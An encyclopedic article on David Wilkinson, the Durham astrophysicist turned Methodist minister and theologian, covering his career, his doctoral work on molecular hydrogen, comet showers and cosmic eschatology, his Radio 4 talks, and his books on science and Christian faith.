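# David Wilkinson, Astrophysicist, Methodist Minister and Durham Theologian

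## From physics student to Methodist minister and college principal

David Wilkinson (born 1963) is a British theologian, Methodist minister and former astrophysicist who has spent most of his working life in Durham, in north-east England. He holds two doctorates from Durham University, one in theoretical astrophysics (1987) and one in systematic theology (2004), the study of how Christian beliefs fit together. He was Principal of St John's College, Durham, from 2006 to 2023, and is a professor in the university's Department of Theology and Religion. Few clergy have research doctorates in both science and theology, and it is even more unusual for a Methodist to head a college that began as a training school for Anglican priests. He is not the Princeton cosmologist David T. Wilkinson (1935–2002), after whom NASA named a satellite that mapped the afterglow of the Big Bang.

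### Physics at Durham

Wilkinson grew up in a Methodist household in a former mining village near Durham and found church boring, as Times Higher Education reported in *Matthew, Mark, Luke Skywalker and, er, John* (2005). In his early teens he believed in a God who made the universe "and then went off for a cup of coffee", as he puts it in Polymath World Channel's podcast interview *Astrophysics and Theology*. That changed when he was 17. He had started going to a Christian youth group and was listening to Bob Dylan, who was then singing about Jesus, and he read the Gospels for himself for the first time. He says science played no part in the change.

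He was one of three pupils from his comprehensive, a non-selective state school, to go to university. He chose physics partly because he was reasonably good at maths and hoped to avoid essays. Durham started its first-year physicists on quantum theory and general relativity, and he scraped through that year's exams with 51 per cent before the subject began to make sense to him. He graduated in 1984.

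Wilkinson says his new faith made physics more interesting, because he now thought he knew whose work he was studying. He adds that this is hindsight, and that at 19 he would only have said that if Jesus was Lord on Sundays, the same had to be true from Monday to Saturday in the physics department. He had told Times Higher Education much the same story twenty years before the podcast. He tells it to counter the conflict model, the view that science and religion make rival claims about the same things, so that one must be wrong. His story is only partial evidence against that model, because a person can happily hold two sets of beliefs for forty years without their being consistent.

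Wilkinson already felt called to the ministry when he finished his degree, but the people he consulted told him it was too early and that he should continue with physics for a while. He could have gone into particle physics, but Arnold Wolfendale, the cosmic-ray physicist who ran the department and later became Astronomer Royal, wanted him for astrophysics. Wolfendale remarked that a Christian would find the religious questions easier to see there. Wilkinson calls him "a very wise operator". He received his doctorate, on hydrogen gas and the formation of stars in galaxies, in 1987.

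During those years, Wilkinson attended a summer school at the University of Sussex with forty or fifty of the country's astrophysics research students. In the pub one evening, one of them took about half an hour to convince him that God did not exist. Wilkinson walked back to his room thinking he should give up Christianity. There he opened the bedside Bible at the first chapter of John's Gospel, and decided that the argument had dealt with an impersonal deity and left out the claim that God became a human being. An atheist could fairly answer that God must exist to have become human. Wilkinson's reply is that the case for Christianity rests on how well it makes sense of many things together, rather than on a single conclusive proof.

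### Why he left research, and how the questions followed him

Wilkinson moved to theology straight after his doctorate. "I've always loved science," he told the Singaporean church magazine Methodist Message in *Stars, planets and aliens* (2023), and he denies that disappointment with research drove him out. He felt God was calling him to a kind of Christian leadership that a scientist's career would not fully cover. He had enjoyed both the work and the company. The whole Durham department met for coffee every morning and expected even those who had been up all night running computer programs to attend. He assumed he was giving all this up for good, and was at peace about it.

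His parents, Methodists themselves, were "really disappointed", because they had pictured him as a great professor. Some church friends worried that academic theology would weaken his zeal or make him a liberal. The warmest reactions came from fellow scientists, many of them not Christians, who wanted to talk about where the laws of physics come from and why human beings can understand them.

At Cambridge, Wilkinson read theology at Fitzwilliam College while training for the ministry at Wesley House, a Methodist college, and took his BA in 1989. He wrote an undergraduate dissertation with John Polkinghorne, who had resigned a Cambridge chair in mathematical physics to become an Anglican priest. Polkinghorne had recently returned to the city and was teaching a course on theology and science. Wilkinson still speaks of him as a model of how to be authentic as both a scientist and a minister.

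Methodism began in the eighteenth century as a revival movement within the Church of England, led by the priest John Wesley, and became a separate church after his death. Like parish priests, its ministers preach, baptise, lead communion and look after a congregation, or often several. They have less say than Anglican priests in where they work, because the Methodist Conference, the church's governing assembly, sends them to their posts. Wilkinson's first post was in Letchworth, north of London, from 1990 to 1991. He then moved to Liverpool, where he was minister of Elm Hall Drive Methodist Church and chaplain at the University of Liverpool until 1999.

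The congregation wanted to talk about science. People asked him how he could be a scientist and a Christian, how they should read the opening chapters of Genesis, and whether there was life elsewhere in the universe. His favourite example comes from the church's Wednesday lunch club for the elderly, where a woman of 80, who had left school at 14 and had never lived outside Liverpool, asked him about Stephen Hawking's theory of quantum gravity. The story sounds like one he has told often, but it fits the dates, since his first book on Hawking appeared in 1993, two years into the Liverpool post, when he had no university position in either of his subjects. Ministry gave him a reason to write about science and an audience outside academia.

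Wilkinson returned to Durham in 1999 as St John's College's fellow in Christian apologetics, the reasoned explanation and defence of Christian belief to people who doubt it. In 2004 he finished his theology doctorate and became Wesley Research Lecturer in Theology and Science in the university's theology department. Times Higher Education reported that the Methodist Church paid part of the cost of the post, which left him free to lecture to non-academic audiences in Britain and abroad. His talks on the spirituality of the *Star Wars* films could draw more than 1,000 people.

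### A Methodist at the head of St John's

St John's opened in 1909, with £2 in capital, to train Anglican clergy, and became a full college of the university ten years later, according to the college's *Our history*. Most of its members are now ordinary students of any subject, around 600 undergraduates and 280 postgraduates by the college's count. Another 100 or so belong to Cranmer Hall, a theological college set up within St John's in 1958 and led by its own head, the Warden. Cranmer Hall's *Our Vision* describes it as "Anglican and Evangelical", meaning that it belongs to the Church of England and to the Protestant tradition that puts most weight on the Bible and on personal conversion. St John's is one of only two "recognised colleges" at Durham, according to Co-Curate's *St John's College*. It runs its own finances and constitution, though the university's council must approve its choice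 of principal.

In December 2005 the college named Wilkinson to succeed Stephen Sykes, a former Anglican bishop. He needed the Methodist Church's permission to accept, because it decides where its ministers serve. The post would put a Methodist in charge of an institution with an Anglican foundation and an Anglican training college inside it. The two churches had signed a covenant in 2003 to work towards unity, but they remained separate and could not simply exchange ministers. But Wilkinson had already worked at the college, and Methodists also train there, in its Wesley Study Centre. Liz Kent, later the college's chaplain, prepared for ordination at the centre, as St John's College, Durham, mentioned in *New Chaplain appointed at St John's College*.

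N. T. Wright, then Bishop of Durham, preached at Wilkinson's inauguration as principal. In his sermon, which he later published online as *City on a Hill* (2016), Wright called the divide between Anglican and Methodist "a very small gap within an essentially united family". He thought the gaps between the arts and the sciences and between the university and the church were serious, and told Wilkinson that his background equipped him to bridge them.

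Wilkinson was principal from 2006 to 2023. Cranmer Hall's staff page, *Revd Professor David Wilkinson*, gives "2016 to 2023", but the 2016 is surely a typing slip. Wright preached the sermon in Durham Cathedral on 17 October 2006, the college's own list of principals has 2006 to 2023, and the university thanked Wilkinson for 17 years of service when he left. He became a professor in 2011, and Archdeacon in the Dales, an Anglican archdeacon's blog, congratulated him that January in *Durham News* (2011).

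While Wilkinson was principal, the college celebrated its centenary in 2009. In 2012 it opened the Garth, an accommodation block with accessible rooms, and an extension to the dining room. A new library and learning centre followed in 2018. His post was part-time, and a principal shares such projects with a college council, senior staff and donors, so they are better evidence of how the college fared than of his own initiative. A fund he launched in 2023 is more clearly his. It was set up to help students from lower-income and ethnic-minority backgrounds and those who, like him, were the first in their family to go to university. Two students a year would get up to half of their first-year accommodation costs, and alumni and friends had given almost £30,000 by the launch, according to St John's College, Durham, in *Launch of the David Wilkinson First Generation Scholarship*. He pointed out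 that in his own student days grants had covered living expenses as well as tuition.

The Archbishop of Canterbury gave him the Lanfranc Award for Education and Scholarship in 2022. The citation, as quoted in St John's College, Durham's *Principal David Wilkinson receives Archbishop's Award for Education*, was mostly about his work as a communicator who brought science and faith into dialogue, with very little about running a college.

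### His present post

Wilkinson stepped down as principal in August 2023. In a letter to the college, *An announcement from Principal David Wilkinson*, he explained that St John's had come through the worst of the pandemic and would benefit from fresh leadership. He also felt he could no longer do justice to the job alongside Equipping Christian Leadership in an Age of Science (ECLAS), a project at the college that helps church leaders engage with science. New funding let him direct ECLAS full-time. Jolyon Mitchell, a scholar of religion and peacebuilding, succeeded him on 1 September, as Durham University had announced in *Professor Jolyon Mitchell appointed new Principal of St John's College* (2023).

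Descriptions of him since then differ slightly. The podcast's blurb still calls him principal. In November 2025 Durham University's *Staff profile* listed him as a professor and as "Project Director, ECLAS"; by August 2026 the university had replaced the second title with "Principal Investigator of St John's College". A principal investigator is the researcher responsible for a grant, not the head of a college. Cranmer Hall calls him Director of ECLAS, as does *Rev Prof David Wilkinson*, his author page at Premier Christianity, a magazine that published his article on the Artemis II Moon mission in 2026. The university probably changed his title but not his work. As of late 2026, he is Professor in the Department of Theology and Religion and Director of ECLAS.

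Durham Cathedral also installed him as an honorary ecumenical canon on 14 January 2024, according to Durham Cathedral (2024). The dean, Philip Plyming, conducted the installation and had been Warden of Cranmer Hall while Wilkinson was principal. Ecumenical canons come from churches other than the Church of England and advise the cathedral from the perspective of their own traditions, according to the Centre for Catholic Studies' *CCS Newsletter Issue 47 Epiphany 2024* (2024). Wilkinson was one of the cathedral's first three ecumenical canons.

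### Three minutes on Radio 4

Far more people have heard Wilkinson on the radio than have read his theology. By the time he became a professor, he was already a regular contributor to *Thought for the Day*, a talk of just under three minutes from a religious point of view on something in the news. BBC Radio 4 broadcasts it at about 7.50 from Monday to Saturday during *Today*, its morning news programme, and about thirty contributors take turns to write and read it. *Today* had an average of 6.5 million listeners in 2009, according to a paper on the slot by the think tank Ekklesia. In an undated copy of the BBC's contributor list, *Regular Contributors*, Wilkinson's is the only one of 24 entries to mention a doctorate in science.

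Wilkinson often uses science when he talks about faith. Durham University reported in *Durham theologians reflect on faith, justice and the cosmos* (2025) that in September 2025 he explained that the carbon in human bodies came from stars that died billions of years ago, and set this beside Christian beliefs about creation and human significance. On BBC Radio 4's *Thought for the Day* for 8 December 2025, he began with new measurements showing that the ozone hole over Antarctica was still shrinking. He said that British scientists had first observed the hole forty years earlier, that governments had agreed the Montreal Protocol two years after that, and that the hole should close by the 2060s. He then said that God's becoming flesh at Christmas shows a long-term commitment to the physical world, and that science is a gift that helps to heal it. The ozone story offers an example of patience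 rewarded that a listener can accept without the theology, but it does not support the doctrine, and he did not claim that it did.

Some of the talks contain no science. In April 2026, Wilkinson retold the parable of the Good Samaritan on *Thought for the Day* for the centenary of Queen Elizabeth II's birth. He then described a dinner in the United States with a Jewish scholar and an African American scholar who disagreed vehemently about politics but found that sharing a meal made them neighbours.

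The slot has persistent critics. In 2017 John Humphrys, the senior presenter of *Today*, called it "deeply, deeply boring" much of the time, and inappropriate for a news programme. The National Secular Society took up his remarks in *Thought for the Day "inappropriate", says John Humphrys* (2017), and added that the BBC gives the platform mainly to Christians and excludes non-religious speakers. The society campaigns on such matters, but the contributor list supports its first complaint, since only six of the 24 are Muslim, Jewish, Sikh, Hindu or Buddhist. Wilkinson wrote a reply for the *Radio Times*, as the blogger jmtd, a former St John's student, noted at the time in *In defence of "Thought for the Day"*. jmtd is an atheist who valued the slot because it let him hear from believers, whom he no longer met in daily life.

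Wilkinson usually describes science and faith as a conversation in which each side can question the other. *Thought for the Day* fits awkwardly with that account because nobody replies to the speaker. He has continued to appear on it nonetheless, and BBC Radio 4 broadcast his latest talk on 23 November 2026.

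## Two doctoral theses, on galaxies and on the end of the universe

In his first doctoral thesis, *Molecular hydrogen in galaxies*, Wilkinson (1987) studied the cold gas from which new stars form and tried to work out how much of it the Milky Way contains. The subject is close to what he told Radio 4 listeners, that the carbon in their bodies came from dead stars. Arnold Wolfendale supervised him. In the preface he lists six papers with N. C. Rana of the Tata Institute in Bombay, one of them then under review, and a seventh, on comets, with Wolfendale and M. E. Bailey of Manchester. He dedicated the thesis to "my friend and Lord Jesus Christ" and printed beneath the dedication a passage from Colossians about Christ as the one in whom all things hold together. The theology thesis he finished seventeen years later has a section on the same passage.

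### Weighing gas that hardly shines

Gas makes up about a tenth of the mass of a spiral galaxy's disc, and most of it is hydrogen. Single hydrogen atoms are easy to map because they emit radio waves at a wavelength of 21 centimetres. In dense clouds about ten degrees above absolute zero, where stars form, the atoms join in pairs to make molecular hydrogen, H₂. Astronomers usually detect cold molecules by the radiation they emit as their rotation slows. But the two atoms in H₂ are identical and share their electric charge evenly, so the molecule radiates very weakly. Collisions in such cold gas also rarely have enough energy to set it rotating. Astronomers can see H₂ directly only in special places, such as gas heated by a shock wave.

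They look for carbon monoxide (CO) instead. It forms in the same clouds, its charge is unevenly distributed, and collisions with H₂ easily set it rotating, after which it emits at 2.6 millimetres. Converting the brightness of the CO into an amount of hydrogen is difficult. Astronomers multiply by a conversion factor, but when Wilkinson was writing, the published values ranged from about 2 to 15. A team based in Massachusetts and at Stony Brook used 7.2, which implied that H₂ was the main gas in the inner Galaxy. Wolfendale's group at Durham used gamma rays, which cosmic rays produce when they strike hydrogen of either kind, and got a value of about 3 near the Sun and less further in.

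Wilkinson asked how much H₂ there had to be to account for the stars. He compared maps of star formation with maps of gas, and found that star formation followed H₂ better than it followed atomic hydrogen or all the gas together. He wrote the relation as

star formation rate ∝ (surface density of H₂)ᵏ

where surface density means the mass in each square patch of the disc. With the Durham map of H₂, k came out at 1.2 ± 0.2, and with the American map at 0.7 ± 0.2. He then modelled the Galaxy as a set of rings that exchange no gas with one another or with the space outside. Stars turn hydrogen into heavier elements, which are commoner towards the Galaxy's centre, and in his model this pattern appears only if k is greater than 1. That told against the American map. He set k at 1.4 to match the observed pattern, worked back from the star formation to the hydrogen, and compared the hydrogen with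 the CO.

Near the Sun this gave a conversion factor of (2.5 ± 0.5) × 10²⁰ hydrogen atoms per square centimetre for each K km/s of CO emission. The unit K km/s measures the total strength of the CO line, which is its brightness, expressed as a temperature in kelvins, added up over the range of velocities in the gas. Most astronomers now count molecules, and since each has two atoms, his figure becomes 1.25 × 10²⁰ molecules. His estimate of the H₂ in the inner Galaxy was about a fifth of what the American team had claimed.

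His answer agreed with his supervisor's, but it depends on the rings staying closed. He admitted that gas falling into the Galaxy from outside might produce the same pattern of heavy elements even with the American map, and most astronomers now think gas does fall in. The usual figure for the Milky Way's disc today is about 2 × 10²⁰ molecules, give or take 30 per cent. That is well above Wilkinson's value but closer to it than to the American figure, which is 3.6 in the same units. He was right that the factor varies. Astronomers now use lower values near the Galaxy's centre and higher ones for galaxies poor in heavy elements.

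### Comets every thirty million years?

The same clouds were also part of a debate about the extinction of the dinosaurs. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues reported unusually high levels of iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids and comets, in rock from the time the dinosaurs died out. David Raup and Jack Sepkoski then found that extinctions of sea animals seemed to occur about every 26 million years. Some astronomers linked this pattern to the Sun's motion. As the Sun circles the Galaxy, it also moves up and down, passing through the plane of the disc roughly every 30 million years. Gas clouds near the plane might then disturb the Oort Cloud, a swarm of comets thought to surround the solar system, and send a shower of them towards the Earth.

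With Bailey and Wolfendale, Wilkinson calculated how much mass the disturbing objects would need. About 70 per cent of dated craters seemed to cluster in time, so he reckoned that a shower must bring at least twice as many comets as normally arrive over a whole 30-million-year cycle. The fossils showed extinctions in at least eight of ten possible cycles, so a close enough encounter had to happen at least four times out of five. That required objects with an average density above 0.1 solar masses per cubic parsec (a parsec is 3.26 light years), about as much as all the visible matter near the Sun. The gas clouds fell far short, as they would have needed a conversion factor of about 28 instead of 2.5 to be heavy enough. The known stars were not enough either.

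The timing was wrong as well. The Sun moves only about 80 parsecs to either side of the plane, and the layer of clouds extends about as far, so the Sun hardly leaves the clouds and its encounters with them should not cluster strongly in time. The Sun is also close to the plane now, so a shower should be due, but the fossil dates put us about halfway between extinctions. Wilkinson considered whether a recent close encounter might have altered the Sun's path, but found no suitable object massive enough. He concluded that if the 30-million-year rhythm was real, "astronomically induced processes are unlikely to be the primary cause".

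He thought that stars or gas clouds might still cause rarer comet showers, one every 200 to 500 million years. In his 2004 thesis he put the average interval between mass extinctions caused by comets at about 250 million years, about eight times the length of the supposed cycle. Comets would then account for about one mass extinction in the 270 million years that Raup and Sepkoski studied, and he suggested that volcanoes might have caused others.

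Researchers still disagree about whether mass extinctions follow a regular cycle. Some find one of 26 or 27 million years in the fossil record, while others think the statistics are too weak to show one. Nobody has found a convincing astronomical cause, and an infrared survey of the whole sky has found no sign of the dim companion star that some astronomers in the 1980s blamed instead. Few now doubt that an impact played a large part in the death of the dinosaurs. Chemical traces suggest the object was an asteroid, though Wilkinson still wrote of a comet in 2004.

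### The universe speeds up

In his second thesis, *Christian Eschatology and the Physical Universe* (2004), Wilkinson asked what Christians should make of the scientific forecast for the universe's future. Eschatology is the part of theology concerned with the final future of people and the world.

Until 1998, cosmologists expected gravity to be slowing the expansion of the universe. With enough matter, the universe would stop expanding and collapse in a "Big Crunch". With less, it would expand for ever and become cold and dark as the stars went out, which is known as heat death. That year two teams, one under Saul Perlmutter and the other under Brian Schmidt and Adam Riess, found that the expansion was speeding up. They had observed Type Ia supernovae, exploding stars whose true brightness astronomers can work out from the way they fade. How faint one looks then gives its distance, and the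 stretching of its light shows how much the universe has expanded since the explosion. The distant supernovae were fainter, and so further away, than they would have been if the expansion were slowing.

Cosmologists call whatever drives this "dark energy". By 2003, with the help of the satellite named after the other David Wilkinson, they estimated that it made up 73 per cent of the contents of the universe. The Big Crunch seemed to be ruled out, which left heat death. But Wilkinson repeated a warning from the cosmologist Jim Peebles, who admired the new theory's architecture but did not want "to move in just yet". Since 2024, maps of millions of galaxies have given hints that dark energy may be weakening, so the far future is less certain than it seemed when Wilkinson wrote.

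Wilkinson complained that theologians had said almost nothing about any of this. He blamed many theologians' limited knowledge of science, the embarrassing history of end-of-the-world preaching, and the feeling that events billions of years away cannot matter to anyone. One of the main theologians he criticised was Jürgen Moltmann, the German who had done most to put hope for the future back at the centre of Protestant thought. Moltmann wrote of a new creation of "all things", but Wilkinson found that his interest in the non-human world "stops at the edge of the Earth's atmosphere". Wilkinson also wondered whether Moltmann's claim that nothing would be lost in the new creation included dinosaurs and bubonic plague.

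Theologians had had only six years to respond to the supernova discovery, and Wilkinson acknowledged that groups meeting in Princeton and Rome had begun work on the end of the universe. His complaint is stronger if it doesn't depend on that discovery, because physicists had been predicting something like heat death since the 1850s.

Some of the silence had a reason. Keith Ward, a British philosopher and theologian, argued that if the universe exists to produce persons who will love God for ever, its physical fate is irrelevant. Wilkinson answered that the Bible's promises cover the whole creation, and that human beings, made of atoms from old stars, belong with the rest of it. The point about atoms gives his answer little support. We may have needed those stars once, but that does not mean we will always need them. Wilkinson made much the same point when he asked Moltmann whether the star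 that supplied his own carbon would have to be restored.

### A new creation that keeps something of the old

New creation is the Christian hope that God will transform the present world, on the pattern of the resurrection of Jesus. Wilkinson's central claim is that the new creation will both continue this world and break with it. In the Gospels the tomb is empty, and the risen Jesus eats and talks with his friends and teaches them. He is the same person, and God has changed his body instead of discarding it. But distance no longer limits him, and he will not die again. Wilkinson applies this pattern to the universe. Space, time and matter would still be real in the new creation, but time would bring growth without decay.

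He thought Christians went wrong when they dropped either half of this. The *Left Behind* novels, which had sold more than 40 million copies by 2004, begin with believers vanishing to heaven and anticipate the destruction of the Earth. If God is going to throw the world away, there is little point in looking after it. Other Christians stress the goodness of the present world so heavily that they expect the new one simply to continue it, and they have no answer to heat death. He used the physics against this view, arguing that a universe that runs down cannot become the new creation by itself.

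Physics doesn't support the resurrection, though, and everything else depends on the resurrection. Wilkinson went a little further and suggested that the futility of the universe might itself be a pointer to a new creation, but he was careful not to call it a proof. The physicist Steven Weinberg, whom he quotes, thought the same universe seemed pointless. The observations don't favour Wilkinson's reading over Weinberg's.

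Growth without decay is also difficult to explain. Wilkinson told Moltmann that nothing new happens in the present universe without an increase in entropy, or disorder. He used this against Moltmann's picture of eternal life as a kind of cyclical time, but his own idea of the new creation requires novelty without disorder. He asked whether the second law of thermodynamics would be reversed there and did not settle the matter. He can say that God will change the laws of physics, which fits his idea of a break with this world, but the more those laws change, the less he can use physics to describe the new creation.

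The thesis led to a book with the same title, *Christian Eschatology and the Physical Universe* (2010), in which Wilkinson again challenged *Left Behind* and the theologians of hope, along with "the misguided faith of the scientific optimists".

### Two schemes for endless life

The optimists discussed most in the thesis are the physicists Freeman Dyson and Frank Tipler. In 1979 Dyson argued that life could last for ever in a universe that never stopped expanding. Minds would move from flesh into something better suited to extreme cold, perhaps a cloud of dust. As the universe cooled, they would think more slowly and hibernate for longer, so a limited store of energy could sustain an unlimited number of thoughts.

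Tipler's theory required the opposite ending, in which the universe collapses. He imagined computers spreading through it and processing information faster and faster, fitting an infinite number of thoughts into the time before the Big Crunch. He called the final state the Omega Point, identified it with God, and held that it could raise the dead.

Accelerating expansion counts against both schemes. Tipler had predicted that the universe would collapse, and Wilkinson thought that astronomers would soon disprove "Tipler's god". Tipler has since argued that the acceleration will stop. Dyson's minds needed room to build on an ever larger scale, but acceleration carries the galaxies out of one another's reach, and Dyson accepted that life could not last for ever in an accelerating universe. If protons decay, as some theories predict, there will also eventually be no matter left to build with.

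Wilkinson also doubted that a mind is just a way of processing information. He asked whether a computer or a dust cloud would be conscious even if it matched the complexity of the brain. He cited the philosopher Margaret Boden and work in robotics for the view that intelligence depends on having a body that acts in the world, and added that a mind needs other minds to relate to. These objections are less damaging than the physical ones. Dyson's clouds could have senses and company, and many philosophers think that the right organisation is enough for consciousness, whatever the material. Wilkinson himself included "information bearing pattern" among the things that God would transform in the new creation.

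The comparison is uneven, because astronomers could test Tipler's hope with telescopes but cannot test Wilkinson's. Wilkinson would presumably reply that Christian hope rests on a claim about what happened to Jesus, which historians can examine. He defended the empty tomb in the thesis.

In 2004 he wrote only a little more about intelligent machines. He cited the *Terminator* and *Matrix* films as depictions of science out of control and contrasted them with *Armageddon*, in which technology and courage save the world. He was unimpressed by Stephen Hawking's idea that human DNA would have to become more complex to keep ahead of electronic systems. He was writing about films and the far future, and did not discuss the computers of his own day.

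### The Doomsday Argument

He also mentions machines in his discussion of the Doomsday Argument. According to this argument, our place in the order of human births implies that humanity probably has less of a future than we would otherwise think. The physicists Brandon Carter and Richard Gott devised it independently, and the philosopher John Leslie became its chief defender.

Suppose that 100 billion people have been born so far and that only two futures are possible. In one, humanity dies out after 200 billion births. In the other, it spreads through the galaxy and reaches 200 trillion. You start by giving the early end a 1 per cent chance. If you treat yourself as a random draw from everyone who will ever live, the chance of drawing your particular place in the birth order is 1 in 200 billion if the end comes early and 1 in 200 trillion, a thousand times smaller, if it comes late. So the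 odds of an early end rise a thousandfold, from 1:99 to 1,000:99, and its probability rises from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent.

Wilkinson saw no reason to assume that we live at a typical time. He compared the argument with the steady-state theory, whose supporters held that the universe looks much the same at every period and turned out to be wrong. Leslie had an answer to this kind of objection. If someone gives emeralds to three people in one century and to 5,000 in a later one, and you know only that you have an emerald, you should bet that you live in the later century, however different the two centuries are. Leslie's argument doesn't assume that all times are alike, so the comparison with the steady-state theory doesn't apply to it.

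A better objection is that both groups in the emerald story certainly exist, whereas we don't know whether humanity's later people ever will. Some philosophers hold that your being alive is evidence for the more populous future, because it contains more people you could have been. If it has a thousand times as many people, your existence raises its odds a thousandfold, which cancels the shift and takes you back to 1 per cent. Defenders of the Doomsday Argument reply that the same reasoning would make us almost certain of whichever theory of the universe contains the most observers, before anyone had looked through a telescope, and philosophers have not settled the dispute.

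Wilkinson next objected that if the future is still open, there is no fixed total of human beings for anyone to be drawn from. The physicist Paul Davies had defended the argument by appealing to Einstein's view that the future is "already there", and Wilkinson answered that this forced determinism on Einstein. But future events could be as real as past ones without being determined by present causes, and there would then be a definite total even if nobody could predict it. Wilkinson's objection is stronger if the future really is open, as he believed partly on theological grounds. Leslie conceded more to this objection than to the other two, writing in a passage Wilkinson quotes that the most the argument could do might be to refute the view that humanity's spread across the galaxy was "virtually certain".

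The last was about who counts as human. Wilkinson asked whether we should include intelligent beings elsewhere, or "intelligent machines that might come after us", and thought the argument would collapse if we did, but including machines does not make it collapse. Suppose 200 billion humans are followed by 200 trillion machines. If the machines count, your early place in the order is a thousand times less likely than if they never appeared, so the argument makes a future full of machines less probable. If they do not count, humanity stops at 200 billion, as the argument led us to expect, though "doomsday" might then mean only that machines had taken over from us. Leslie accepted wider or narrower definitions of the group, so long as people adjusted what they meant by doom.

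Beings elsewhere in the universe are a bigger problem for his argument. If there are far more than 200 trillion of them whatever happens to us, and they all count, then our own future hardly changes the total and the thousandfold shift disappears. A defender can exclude them, but needs a reason for counting only human beings, and there is no agreed one.

Wilkinson also gave a theological answer, writing that the argument "does not make sense" if God has purposes for the end of the universe and human beings have a special place in it. A believer who was sure enough of a long human future could dismiss odds of a thousand to one. But in the rest of the thesis Wilkinson defends the hope that God will remake the world, which God could do even if humanity died out next century.

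## The books on science and Christian faith

Wilkinson has written or edited more than a dozen books, mostly for general readers. They include an introduction to Stephen Hawking, a guide to the spirituality of *Star Wars* and a commentary on creation in the Bible. He takes much the same view of science and religion in all of them.

### Two answers about a kettle

In *Thinking About God, Can Science Help*, Wilkinson uses the example of a boiling kettle to argue against the conflict model. Asked why it is boiling, one person may say that heat is speeding up the water molecules until bubbles form, and another that she wants a cup of tea. He argues that the universe could likewise have come from a quantum fluctuation and also be God's creation, since the first statement describes a mechanism and the second a purpose.

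The kettle analogy shows that two explanations can both be true, but not that the universe has a purpose. We can confirm the purpose of boiling the kettle because we already know that people drink tea, and we can ask the person who put it on.

He also talks about levels of description. He joked to Times Higher Education that he used to think chemists were people who couldn't quite do physics, and biologists people who couldn't quite do chemistry. He now holds that molecules, living things and human societies each need their own science, and that theology describes the world at a further level. But chemists never need an atom to break the laws of physics, whereas Christians believe in the resurrection, which is a claim about a body as well as about God. Wilkinson accepts this, and pictures science and theology as overlapping circles. He says that the scientist in him wants to ask about the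 evidence for the resurrection.

The physicist and theologian Ian Barbour sorted views of science and religion into conflict, independence, dialogue and integration, and Wilkinson chooses dialogue. He rejects independence because cosmologists and theologians both have things to say about the future of the universe. He rejects integration because scientific theories change too quickly to build a theology on. This fits his critical realism, the view that scientific and theological theories describe a real world, but partially and open to correction. In a 2013 essay for Fuller Studio, he compared cosmology to detective work. He criticised both scientists who present their models as absolute truth and Christians who dismiss a model as "only a theory".

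Some critics doubt that the dialogue runs both ways. In *Fulsome accommodationism in the journal Nature* (2016), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True, the biologist Jerry Coyne wrote that science establishes what is true and "religion has to deal with it". He was answering another writer, but most of Wilkinson's examples fit his description. Astronomers gave theologians a new problem about the end of the universe, and no theologian has given astronomers a new problem in return. Wilkinson does credit belief in a faithful creator with encouraging early scientists to look for universal laws, but those scientists worked centuries ago.

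One of Wilkinson's own stories also supports Coyne's argument. N. C. Rana, who collaborated with Wilkinson in the 1980s, hoped that the universe held enough dark matter for a Big Crunch. Rana admitted that, as a Hindu, he was drawn to a universe that is repeatedly reborn. The observations suggested otherwise, and his hopes didn't change them. Wilkinson can reply that he wants theologians only to help with questions that measurements leave open, not to correct the measurements.

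### Hawking's universe without an edge

Wilkinson's first book was *God, the Big Bang and Stephen Hawking* (1993), which he revised in 2001 as *God, Time and Stephen Hawking*. He returned to the subject with David Hutchings, a physics teacher, in *God, Stephen Hawking and the Multiverse* (2020). Hawking's views had hardened in the meantime. In *A Brief History of Time* (1988) he was still asking why the universe goes to "all the bother of existing", but by 2010, according to the Church Times, he "had no place for God".

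Hawking wanted to explain how the universe began without anything outside it starting it. If physicists use general relativity to run the universe's expansion backwards, they reach a singularity, a point of infinite density at which the equations fail. To describe the universe before it was about 10⁻⁴³ seconds old, they need a theory that combines gravity with quantum physics, and they have not agreed on one. So they cannot calculate the universe's starting conditions, and some believers thought God must have set them.

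In 1983 Hawking and James Hartle proposed a universe with no starting edge. In relativity, with only one direction of space for simplicity, the separation *s* between two nearby events is given by

ds² = −c²dt² + dx²

where *t* is time, *x* is distance and *c* is the speed of light. The minus sign makes time different from space. If *t* is replaced by −iτ, where i is the square root of −1, the equation becomes

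ds² = c²dτ² + dx²

and time behaves like another direction in space. In the Hartle–Hawking model this happens near the beginning, and space and time together close up smoothly, like the Earth's surface at the South Pole. The past is finite but has no first edge, and asking what came before is like asking what lies south of the Pole. "What place, then, for a creator?" Hawking wrote. Physicists still disagree about whether the calculation works. In 2017 Neil Turok and two colleagues argued that it would produce a wildly irregular universe, and Hartle and others disputed their method.

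Wilkinson is happy for Hawking to be right. He thinks Hawking's theory would dispose only of a "god of the gaps", a god whom believers use to explain whatever scientists can't, and who has less to do each time scientists find an explanation. Augustine had argued some 1,600 years ago that God created the universe with time and not in time, so Christians never needed a moment before the beginning. They also believe that God keeps the universe in existence throughout its history. Wilkinson quotes the physicist Don Page, who worked with Hawking and pointed out that a circle has no beginning but is still drawn by an artist, just as a line with two ends is.

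Wilkinson then asks where the laws of physics come from, since Hawking's explanation of the universe's origin relies on quantum theory and gravity. He also asks why there is something rather than nothing, and why human mathematics fits the world so well. He calls these questions pointers to God but says none of them proves God's existence. His own belief rests on the claim that God became a human being in Jesus.

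In *The Grand Design* (2010), Hawking and Leonard Mlodinow gave a partial answer, writing that the laws of physics are an accident of the slice of the universe we live in, according to Scientific American's *Hawking versus God*. Their preferred theory, M-theory, allows about 10⁵⁰⁰ universes with different laws. But Wilkinson asks where M-theory itself comes from.

The physicist Jon Butterworth, an atheist, made a better objection in Physics World's *Talking Hawking and God*. Replying to the theologian Alister McGrath, who had asked the same question about the laws, he said it made little difference to our understanding whether we called the first cause God or some earlier kind of quantum vacuum. Wilkinson denies that he is filling a gap, because scientists have to assume the laws before they can explain anything. Even if he is right, an unexplained God is no obvious improvement on unexplained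 laws. Many philosophers who believe in God reply that God exists necessarily and the laws don't. Wilkinson doesn't think philosophical arguments can prove God, so he has to rely on the case for Jesus.

He is similarly cautious about fine-tuning, the observation that life would be impossible if some of the basic numbers in physics were slightly different. If there are enough universes, some will suit life, and we could only find ourselves in one of those. Wilkinson objects that other universes are metaphysical speculation until someone finds physical evidence of them. The same is true of a creator, which he seems to accept, since he presents the two as alternative explanations.

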